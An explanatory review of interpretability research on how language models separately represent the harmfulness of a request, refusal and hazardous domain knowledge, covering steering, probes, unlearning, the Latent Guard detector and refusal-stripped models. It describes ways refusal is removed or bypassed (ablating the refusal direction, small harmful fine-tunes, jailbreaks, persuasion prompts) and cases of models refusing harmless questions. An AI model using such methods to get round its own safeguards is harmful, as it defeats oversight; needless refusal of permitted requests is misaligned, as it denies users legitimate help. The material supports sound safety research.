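# Harmfulness, refusal and domain knowledge as separate representations in language models

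## What harmfulness, refusal and domain knowledge mean inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that answers in a chat window. Researchers have looked inside such models to study how they represent the harmfulness of a request, the refusal to carry it out, and the knowledge needed to carry it out.

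Suppose a user asks an instruction-tuned model how to make a strain of influenza spread more easily between people. The model's internal activity may differ from its activity on a question about flu vaccines, so that an observer could tell from the activity alone that the request is dangerous. That difference is the harm signal, and "recognition" means only that the signal is present. The model may also refuse to answer. Domain knowledge is whatever the model knows of the virology needed for a correct answer, and it may lack that knowledge.

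Harmfulness, refusal and domain knowledge usually occur together, but not always. A model can refuse a question that it could not have answered anyway, or answer a dangerous one fluently but wrongly. It can also refuse a harmless request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, declined to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. These examples don't show whether the three are separate inside the network, since two behaviours can vary independently and still share most of their internal mechanisms. Whether they are separate matters to a developer who wants the model not to answer the influenza question, because detecting the request, training the model to refuse it and removing its knowledge of virology are different tasks.

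### Activations, directions and probes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (about thirty in a small open model). At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A mechanism called attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activations at the end of a request can reflect the whole request.

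In a model of seven or eight billion parameters the list has roughly 4,000 entries. That makes it a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the work on model internals rests on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as such arrows, so that moving one way along an arrow means "more of this". The cheapest method for finding one is the difference in means. A researcher runs a group of prompts A and a group B through the model, averages the activations h of each group at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts:

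$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The direction r is a candidate harmfulness direction if A contains harmful prompts and B harmless ones, and a candidate refusal direction if A contains refused prompts and B accepted ones. It is only a candidate because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, including ones the researcher didn't consider.

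A linear probe is a classifier that scores a model's activations by taking a weighted sum of their entries, with weights learned from labelled examples. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A high AUROC shows that something in the activations tracks the labels, but not that the model uses it or that it represents harm, since the probe may have learned to spot words like "kill".

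Steering can show that a direction has some causal effect on behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. In the best-known example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found one direction in each that affected refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, even a question about the benefits of yoga. Removing it barely changed general-knowledge scores. The researchers cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

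### Measuring hazardous knowledge, and removing it

Researchers usually measure domain knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with experts in biology, chemistry and computer security (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. It is a proxy because a public list of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist in misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can assist, since it may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

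Having to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter appears to suppress refusal (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026). In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78 and 86 percent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, and only one refused any of them (0.6 percent). WMDP therefore measures knowledge with very little interference from refusal, but it cannot predict behaviour in conversation. A model might score 86 percent and still refuse every dangerous request that a user typed in plain words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the chemistry questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting.

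Refusal leaves a model's knowledge in place, and people have found many ways around refusal. This has led to interest in unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer produce chosen knowledge. The developer uses two bodies of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. Training then disrupts the model's activations on the forget set while keeping those on the retain set close to their old values. Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and general encyclopaedia text as the retain set. In an early version of their work, the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the WMDP biology questions, which is close to guessing. It lost only 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad exam across dozens of subjects. To check whether the answers were merely hidden, they trained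 probes on the altered model's activations using half of the questions, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half.

This treatment preserved the model's knowledge of college biology but not of introductory virology. The virology behind a dangerous answer about influenza is largely what a medical student or vaccine developer needs, so a method that removes both makes the model worse at the subject without finding the dangerous part. (Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.) Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, call the underlying condition entanglement, meaning that the forget and retain domains share structure in the network, whether representations, processing pathways or parameters.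 The more they share, the harder it should be to change one without affecting the other.

Even a clean harm signal only marks a request as dangerous. The knowledge of virology that an answer would draw on is separate, so deleting the signal does not remove it.

### Four meanings of "separate"

Researchers who report that a model represents two things separately may be making any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

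The weakest claim is that a probe can read each property from the activations. This is easy to satisfy because most harmful prompts are refused and most harmless ones are accepted, so a probe for refusal will also predict harm fairly well. Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused are more informative, because in those cases the two properties differ.

A stronger claim is that the two directions are geometrically distinct, meaning that their cosine similarity is low. The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Zhao and colleagues, who read harm and refusal at two different tokens, found a cosine of around 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of refused instructions had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted ones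 −0.14. Low cosines need a comparison like this because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. By that standard, a cosine of 0.5 indicates strong similarity, even though the two directions may look quite different on a chart.

Two directions are separable by steering if pushing along one does something that pushing along the other does not. Directions that differ geometrically can fail this test, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) show in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed eleven refusal directions from eleven kinds of prompt, among them hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, steering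 along any of the eleven raised refusals from 50 percent to at least 92 percent, on both benign prompts and prompts that deserved refusal. The style of the refusal varied, from moral disapproval to terse confusion. On Qwen-7B, however, the direction from incomplete questions had little effect at the strength they report. The directions also looked less interchangeable when removed than when added. After the direction from safety refusals was removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or addressed to the model as if it were human.

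The most demanding test damages the model's weights, the parameters that are set in training and stay the same across prompts. If the damage destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the result is a dissociation. A single dissociation is ambiguous, because the lost ability may just have been more fragile. A double dissociation, in which a second kind of damage has the reverse effect, is much harder to explain that way. Arditi and colleagues showed half of a double dissociation by removing refusal while general exam knowledge remained. Their result doesn't show that a model can lose its knowledge of virology and keep its refusals, or that hazardous knowledge behaves like the knowledge in a general exam.

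### What a comparison puts into a direction

All but the last of these tests usually start from a direction, and a direction is only as good as the two groups behind it. An invented model makes this plain. Let its activations have just three entries: the first rises with harm, the second with refusal, the third with biology. (Real activations come with no such labels, which is the whole difficulty.) Four groups of prompts have these averages:

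- refused harmful biology, such as the influenza question: (2, 2, 3)
- accepted harmful biology, the same sort of question when the refusal fails: (2, 0, 3)
- accepted harmless biology, such as a question about vaccines: (0, 0, 3)
- harmless small talk: (0, 0, 0)

The table gives the difference in means for four choices of groups, and the cosine of each result with the three pure axes.

| Comparison | Difference | Harm | Refusal | Biology |
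|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful biology minus accepted harmless biology | (2, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Refused harmful biology minus small talk | (2, 2, 3) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Accepted harmful biology minus accepted harmless biology | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused harmful biology minus accepted harmful biology | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting accepted harmless biology from refused harmful biology cancels out the shared subject, but the result still mixes harm and refusal in equal parts, and more data from those two groups won't separate them. Using small talk as the baseline is worse, because the resulting "harmfulness direction" points more towards biology than towards harm. Removing that direction from the model would lower a harmless vaccine question at (0, 0, 3) to about 1.4 on the biology axis. Only comparing accepted harmful biology with accepted harmless biology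 isolates harm, but accepted harmful prompts are the hardest to collect because a well-trained model accepts few of them.

Published work uses several of these designs under one name. Arditi and colleagues subtracted harmless general instructions from harmful ones, so their two groups differed in harm, in refusal and to some extent in subject. Joad and colleagues subtracted benign prompts that the model answered from prompts that warranted a refusal and got one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* follows the 2024 method but sorts its prompts by whether the model refused them. If the accepted prompts in the invented model were half harmful biology and half harmless biology, their average would be (1, 0, 3). Subtracting that from refused harmful biology would give (1, 2, 0), which is a purer refusal direction than the one from harmful against harmless prompts, but still has a cosine of 0.45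 with harm, compared with 0.89 with refusal.

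## Harmfulness and refusal read at two different tokens

Separating harm from refusal in the invented model required harmful prompts that the model had accepted. Zhao and colleagues, whose study appeared in July 2025 and was revised in July 2026, gathered such prompts for three open chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion). Earlier studies of refusal had mostly read a model's activations at the last token of the input. Zhao and colleagues also read them at the last token of the user's own words, and they argue that harmfulness shows up mainly there, while refusal shows up mainly at the end of the input.

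### The end of the instruction and the end of the template

Chat software wraps the user's text in a template before the model receives it. The template is a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn starts and stops and where the reply begins. The input therefore has two natural end points, the last token of the instruction and, a few markers later, the last token of the template. The activations at either point can reflect the whole request.

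The closing markers affect refusal. The table gives the percentage of instructions from AdvBench, a public set of plainly harmful requests, that each model refused with and without the markers.

| Model | With closing markers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2 | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Zhao and colleagues infer that the models may not form their refusal signal until they process the markers. The figures support a weaker claim. Without the markers, Llama 2 still refused 85 percent of the requests and even Llama 3 refused more than half, so part of the signal must exist earlier. Omitting the markers also gives a model an input format it rarely met in training, which could weaken refusal by making the model behave less like an assistant. The counts are also slightly imprecise, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained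 a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". When Joad and colleagues compared phrase matching with human judgments, the two agreed on 90 percent of replies to a deliberately confusing set of prompts.

### Which group the misbehaving prompts join

To see what each token reflects, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts at each layer, and did the same for accepted harmless prompts. This gives two centres, written μ. A new prompt with activations h at layer l then gets a cluster score:

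$$s^l(h) = \cos\left(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

If a prompt has a cosine of 0.81 with the first centre and 0.74 with the second, its score is the difference, 0.07, and it joins the refused harmful group. A prompt with a negative score joins the accepted harmless group. The researchers set the dividing line at zero, so each prompt joins the nearer centre, but they note that the best line may lie elsewhere because the groups probably overlap.

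The two centres differ in both harm and refusal, so the most useful cases are again the prompts that the models handled wrongly. The harmful prompts they accepted came largely from Sorry-Bench, which has 44 categories of prompts, some of which models often answer. The harmless prompts they refused came from XSTest, which uses alarming words in innocent questions. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer a question about how to "strangle" financial options.

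In all three models, accepted harmful prompts mostly grouped with refused harmful ones at the last token of the instruction, and refused harmless prompts mostly grouped with accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the template, prompts instead grouped by whether the model had refused them. This grouping appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two tokens before the end of the instruction and on every template token after it. The instruction's last token was the only one where both accepted harmful and refused harmless prompts grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

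In the invented model, the cluster score can change sign between the two tokens even when both carry some harm signal and some refusal signal. If the refusal entry has a quarter of its full size at the end of the instruction, refused harmful biology averages (2, 0.5, 3). With accepted harmless biology at (0, 0, 3) as the other centre, an accepted harmful prompt at (2, 0, 3) scores +0.16. If the harm entry instead has a quarter of its full size at the end of the template, refused harmful biology averages (0.5, 2, 3), and the accepted harmful prompt moves to (0.5, 0, 3) and scores −0.15. The cluster score therefore shows which property dominates at a token, but not how much of the other is present.

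The representation at the instruction's last token may partly reflect how the sentence ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took harm directions at that token, following Zhao and colleagues. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the token that ended the instruction explained where prompts fell along the direction. After the researchers removed the average effect of each final token, the same prompts still tended to score high in models trained on the same data recipe, with an average corrected correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes. Sentence endings could easily affect the cluster scores. The XSTest prompts that Zhao and colleagues print are questions, while the harmful instructions they print are commands, and some of the accepted prompts behind the harmless centre also came from XSTest. Refused harmless questions might therefore cluster with the accepted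 prompts partly because they are questions. This objection applies less to experiments that intervene on the model.

### Two belief scores for each prompt

To compare harm and refusal prompt by prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged the same kind of score over all L layers, once at each token:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l_{\text{inst}},\ \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l_{\text{inst}},\ \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

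$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l_{\text{post}},\ \mu^l_{\text{refuse}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l_{\text{post}},\ \mu^l_{\text{accept}}\right)\right]$$

Here "inst" marks the end of the instruction and "post" the end of the template. Each pair of centres comes from the same token as the activations. The researchers call these numbers the model's "beliefs" of harmfulness and refusal. That term is too strong, because each number only indicates which of two averages a prompt resembles.

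On Llama 2, the harm and refusal scores rose and fell together for refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts. Refused harmless prompts still had low harm scores. Many accepted harmful prompts had positive harm scores, but others did not, so some of these failures began with a weak harm signal rather than a missing refusal.

Jailbreaks are prompts altered to get past refusal. Most kinds pushed the refusal score below zero, but some of the prompts still had high harm scores. Prompts rewritten to sound persuasive sometimes had negative harm scores too. If the harm signal disappears, a detector that relies on it will miss the request, as the refusal mechanism does.

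### Steering, and the reply-inversion test

To test whether these signals affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues turned them into directions. Their harmfulness direction is the harmful centre minus the harmless centre at the end of the instruction. Their refusal direction is the refused centre minus the accepted centre at the end of the template. They added each direction to the activations of harmless prompts, one layer at a time. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse 94 percent of these prompts, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse 100 percent. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harm signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that it isn't always enough by itself.

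Both directions can therefore cause refusals, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do so for different reasons. The cosine of about 0.1 between them doesn't settle this either, because some of the difference may come from reading them at different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similarly low cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with harm read at the instruction and refusal at a later token. When both directions were taken from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.98, which the paper attributes to overlapping prompt groups.

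Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion test to separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. They put an instruction after the words "User wants to" and added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the pattern in ordinary chat, where a harmful request gets a "no" and a harmless one gets a "certainly". The researchers then steered the model and counted how often it answered "No". Their results on Qwen2 were as follows.

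| Instruction | Reply without steering | Intervention | Usual reply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly |

If the harmfulness direction signals that a request is harmful, that would explain both of its effects. Adding it to the activations for a harmless prompt changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", whereas a weaker refusal direction would have reinforced the "No". In ordinary chat, adding it made models refuse harmless requests, which a general direction for agreeing would not do. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and left the prompt alone, so the difference in replies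 must come from the difference between the directions.

The third row suggests that the refusal direction affects the choice of words. Subtracting it produced "Certainly" for a harmless request, although nothing had made the request more harmful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly encodes "surface-level refusal signals". But a "No" in this test is an answer to a question, not a refusal to answer, so the test doesn't rule out that the direction also encodes something about the reasons for a refusal.

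Two design choices make the comparison in the table less clean. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template, because restricting it to the instruction had almost no effect. They also worded the question differently for Llama 3, since models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original instruction instead. In a later rerun, Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B it first flipped 23 percent, but in a repeat with its strength matched to that of a random direction, it flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for the Llama models.

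### One kind of refusal or several

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for different kinds of harm, using a dataset that sorts harmful instructions by risk category. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. They then subtracted different categories' harmfulness directions on harmful instructions about hate, harassment and violence, and counted how often Qwen2 answered "No" in the reply-inversion test. It answered "No" to 100 percent of the instructions when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content. The rate was 32 percent with the direction for political campaigning and 52 percent with an average over all categories.

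They take this as a sign that the models represent risk in a fine-grained way. It might also reflect subject matter, since a direction computed from hate-speech prompts minus ordinary harmless prompts includes the difference in topic. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject would separate the two explanations. Under either one, a harmfulness direction learned from theft and harassment may work poorly on virology, which matters for the influenza question.

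The other half of the finding, that refusal looks alike across categories, seems to conflict with the eleven distinct refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found. Their directions were stable. When they resampled 32 prompts that warranted refusal and 32 benign ones from the same category, the new directions had cosines of about 0.95 or more with each other. Some of the cosines between categories on Gemma-2-9B show where the results disagree.

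| Pair of refusal directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crime | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and unqualified professional advice | 0.75 |
| General safety and help with crime | 0.73 |
| General safety and unanswerable questions | 0.31 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Wrongly refused harmless prompts and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Joad and colleagues took five sets of requests that models should decline on safety or policy grounds from two datasets. The directions from these sets have an average pairwise cosine of 0.83, close to the 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues report for one category of harm on Qwen2. The low values appear when a model declines for an unrelated reason, such as a question being too vague to answer, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test. Their claim therefore holds reasonably well within harmful requests but not for refusal in general.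 The source of the prompts matters even within harmful requests. The safety prompts from one dataset gave a direction closer to the one from that dataset's unanswerable questions (0.72) than to the one from another dataset's general safety prompts (0.66).

Another comparison by Joad and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the end of the template is mainly about refusal. Using activations from just before the reply, they computed one direction from refused harmful prompts minus accepted benign ones, and another from refused benign prompts minus accepted benign ones. If the model marked refusal the same way whatever its cause, and nothing else differed, the two directions would be the same. If harm and refusal contributed equally, as in the invented model, their cosine would be 0.71. They measured about 0.10, and 0.39 in a separate check against XSTest prompts. Directions from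 refused benign prompts were less stable than the others, but not by nearly enough to explain such a low value. On this evidence, the usual refusal direction contains a good deal that is specific to harmful requests. This is compatible with the cluster scores, because a wrongly refused benign prompt can be nearer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts without having moved straight towards it.

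To explain why such different directions all cause refusal, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on accepted benign ones. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. The researchers describe a shared core of features, plus others tied to particular styles or subjects. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since ten of the eleven kinds were compared against the same pool of benign prompts.

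The directions also influenced the stated reason for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B along the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal they sampled cited the model's own limitations. When they steered it along the general safety direction, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on the other two models, where the first direction most often produced safety refusals. A refusal direction can evidently carry some information about why a model refuses, beyond a signal to produce the word "No".

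### Fine-tuning, and a detector built on the harm score

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with answers that complied. The models began to accept harmful instructions they hadn't been trained on, but the harm scores of those instructions barely changed. This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing while its harm signal stays readable, at least when the fine-tuning is this small and narrow.

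The researchers also compared harmful and harmless prompts that the fine-tuned model accepted, at the end of the template. The difference between the two groups still worked as a refusal direction. Adding it to harmless prompts caused high rates of refusal, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a refusal representation that survived the fine-tuning. This comparison is also the one that isolates harm in the invented model, because neither group was refused, so the result may show that the end of the template carries a harm signal as well.

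Since the harm score survived, the researchers proposed using it as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It computes the harm score at the end of the instruction and flags the prompt if the score is positive. Calculating its two centres takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and running it adds almost no computation because the model already produces these activations before it starts to reply. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage each classified correctly, and its first three columns are kinds of jailbreak that had succeeded against the model being tested.

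| Model and detector | Suffix attacks | Persuasion | Prompt templates | Refused harmless | Accepted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2: Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3: Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
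| Qwen2: Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard wins eleven of the fifteen comparisons, ties one and loses three. Its worst loss is on prompt templates with Qwen2, where it scores 53.5 percent against 91.4. Its largest gains are on persuasion prompts, but it still misses a quarter of them on Qwen2 and more than half on Llama 2. The test on accepted harmful prompts may overstate its performance, because those prompts came from Sorry-Bench, which the researchers also used for the harmful centre.

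Latent Guard did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 92.6 percent of safe prompts and caught 47.2 percent of unsafe ones. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard passed 80.1 percent of safe prompts and caught 34.0 percent of unsafe ones. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7 percent of unsafe prompts but passed only 35.3 percent of safe ones. These gaps could partly reflect the threshold, which stayed at zero for all three models. A different threshold would trade missed requests against false alarms, and an AUROC would show how good that trade could be, which single accuracy figures don't.

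On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20 and 51 percent of harmful text, depending on the category, and Llama Guard 3 caught between 50 and 94 percent. Adding a small number of examples (50, for instance) from the category being tested raised the Qwen2 version to at least 83 percent in every category. The researchers attributed the initial weakness to the narrow range of examples used to compute the centres, which fits their finding that harmfulness directions vary by category. Those categories contain only harmful text, so the results don't show whether false alarms also increased.

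Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same separation holds in larger models. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024 and present the work as an existence proof, noting that other models might interleave harm and refusal or encode them in other ways. *HARC* (2026) reports that the separation also varies by layer, with harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverging most in late layers.

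Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure what the models knew. They labelled a prompt as accepted if the reply contained no refusal phrase, so a wrong answer to the influenza question would count the same as a correct one.

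## The harm signal in base models, refusal-stripped models and reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models that already refused harmful requests, so the harm signal they found might be a side effect of refusal training. This can be tested in base models, which have had no refusal training, and in refusal-stripped models, which are chat models that have lost most of their ability to refuse. If both carry the signal, it does not depend on refusal.

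### Before refusal training and after its removal

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a refusal-stripped version in each of four families of small open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Outside developers had made the stripped versions with the method of Arditi and colleagues, which deletes the refusal direction from the weights.

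Base models have no chat template, so the 12 models share no end-of-template token. Llorente-Saguer instead took, for each entry in the activations, the highest value it reached at any token of the plain prompt. The next step was to fit a direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public set of general tasks. The fitting started from the difference in means and then adjusted the direction w to maximise

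$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,\,j}\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i - x_j)\big)$$

Here x_i holds the activations of a harmful prompt, x_j those of a harmless one, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For each of the 10,000 pairs, the term is close to 1 if the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one. U is therefore a smooth version of AUROC that gradient methods can optimize.

Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from the prompts before fitting anything, because every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that looked only at this punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99.

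The test used 670 harmful prompts, 300 of them from two benchmarks not used in the fitting, and 750 harmless ones, including 250 from XSTest. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.982 over the 12 models. With the threshold set to flag only 1 percent of harmless prompts, it caught 79.7 percent of harmful ones. The plain difference in means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6 percent. The table gives each model's AUROC and detection rate at 1 percent false alarms.

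| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987, 83.6% | 0.988, 83.4% | 0.981, 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987, 84.0% | 0.979, 79.4% | 0.974, 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980, 81.9% | 0.988, 85.7% | 0.991, 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970, 71.3% | 0.981, 76.6% | 0.980, 74.2% |

The study's headline claim is that stripping refusal changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, but its per-model figures include slightly larger drops, 0.007 on Qwen2.5 and 0.005 on Qwen3.5, both still tiny. The detection rates change more but are less certain. The threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 harmless prompts, and the 95 percent interval for the stripped Qwen2.5's detection rate runs from 45.5 to 84.0 percent.

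It's not very surprising that the signal survives. The deleted direction comes from the end of the chat template, while Llorente-Saguer read the tokens of a plain prompt with no template. A direction fitted on those tokens has almost nothing in common with the deleted one, so deleting one was unlikely to disturb the other. The result shows that a model can lose refusal and keep a readable harm signal, as Zhao and colleagues found after fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether harm is still readable at the end of the template in a stripped model.

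The base models' AUROC is about as high as that of the tuned versions, so the signal must form during pretraining. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their harmfulness probes worked on the base models and did not get systematically better after post-training, which includes refusal training.

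It is less clear what the probes detect in a base model. Harmful and ordinary prompts differ in so many ways that even a random direction reached AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74 in Llorente-Saguer's models. The probes separated AdvBench prompts from XSTest prompts slightly better than from Alpaca prompts (0.998 against 0.992), although XSTest should have been harder because its prompts are meant to look harmful. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, did much worse on XSTest, with its AUROC falling from 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86. The contrast between XSTest's questions and AdvBench's commands may again be helping the probe.

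Refusal seems to form later than the harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2, using its released intermediate checkpoints. In the base model, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the finished chat model's refusal direction. Random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations stayed below 0.07 in 95 percent of cases, so the base model has a weak precursor of refusal. The cosine never rose above 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints. By contrast, directions that separate morally loaded stories from neutral ones had nearly settled by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees.

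### Two readings of the same prompts, 73 degrees apart

The instruction-tuned models do have a chat template, so Llorente-Saguer could read the same prompts in two ways. One reading took the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. The other used only the template's last token, where Arditi and colleagues had found their refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer computed a direction from each reading, using the same harmful and harmless prompts, and compared the two at the same layer. The angle between them averaged 73 degrees (a cosine of about 0.3). Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.99 on its own reading.

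Llorente-Saguer subtracted the end-of-template direction from the activations and fitted a new direction to what remained, to test whether harm was readable without the first one. The table gives the AUROC before and after.

| Model | Last template token | Highest value over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.991 → 0.719 | 0.929 → 0.949 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.988 → 0.802 | 0.990 → 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.999 → 0.601 | 0.996 → 0.997 |
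| Gemma-3 | 0.994 → 0.729 | 0.996 → 0.997 |

The signal mostly disappeared at the last template token, but none of it was lost over the prompt. Geometry explains the right-hand column. When two directions are 73 degrees apart, projecting one out of the other leaves sin 73°, or 96 percent, of the other's length.

Llorente-Saguer takes the fall in the left-hand column to mean that each reading concentrates the harm signal along one direction, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Subtracting the difference in means gives the two fitting groups the same average, which puts any new linear direction at a severe disadvantage. The study also gives two AUROCs after the subtraction, 0.601 and 0.813, for what seems to be the same test on Llama-3.2, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

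Given the 73 degrees, "the harmfulness direction" is a misleading phrase, because the direction a researcher finds depends on the prompts, tokens, layer and fitting method. Changing only the tokens produced a mostly new direction that worked just as well. The layer and the scoring rule matter too. Across layers 2 to 20 of Qwen2.5, projecting activations onto the fitted direction gave AUROCs below 0.80, while scoring the same prompts by their angle to a different fitted direction gave AUROCs above 0.95.

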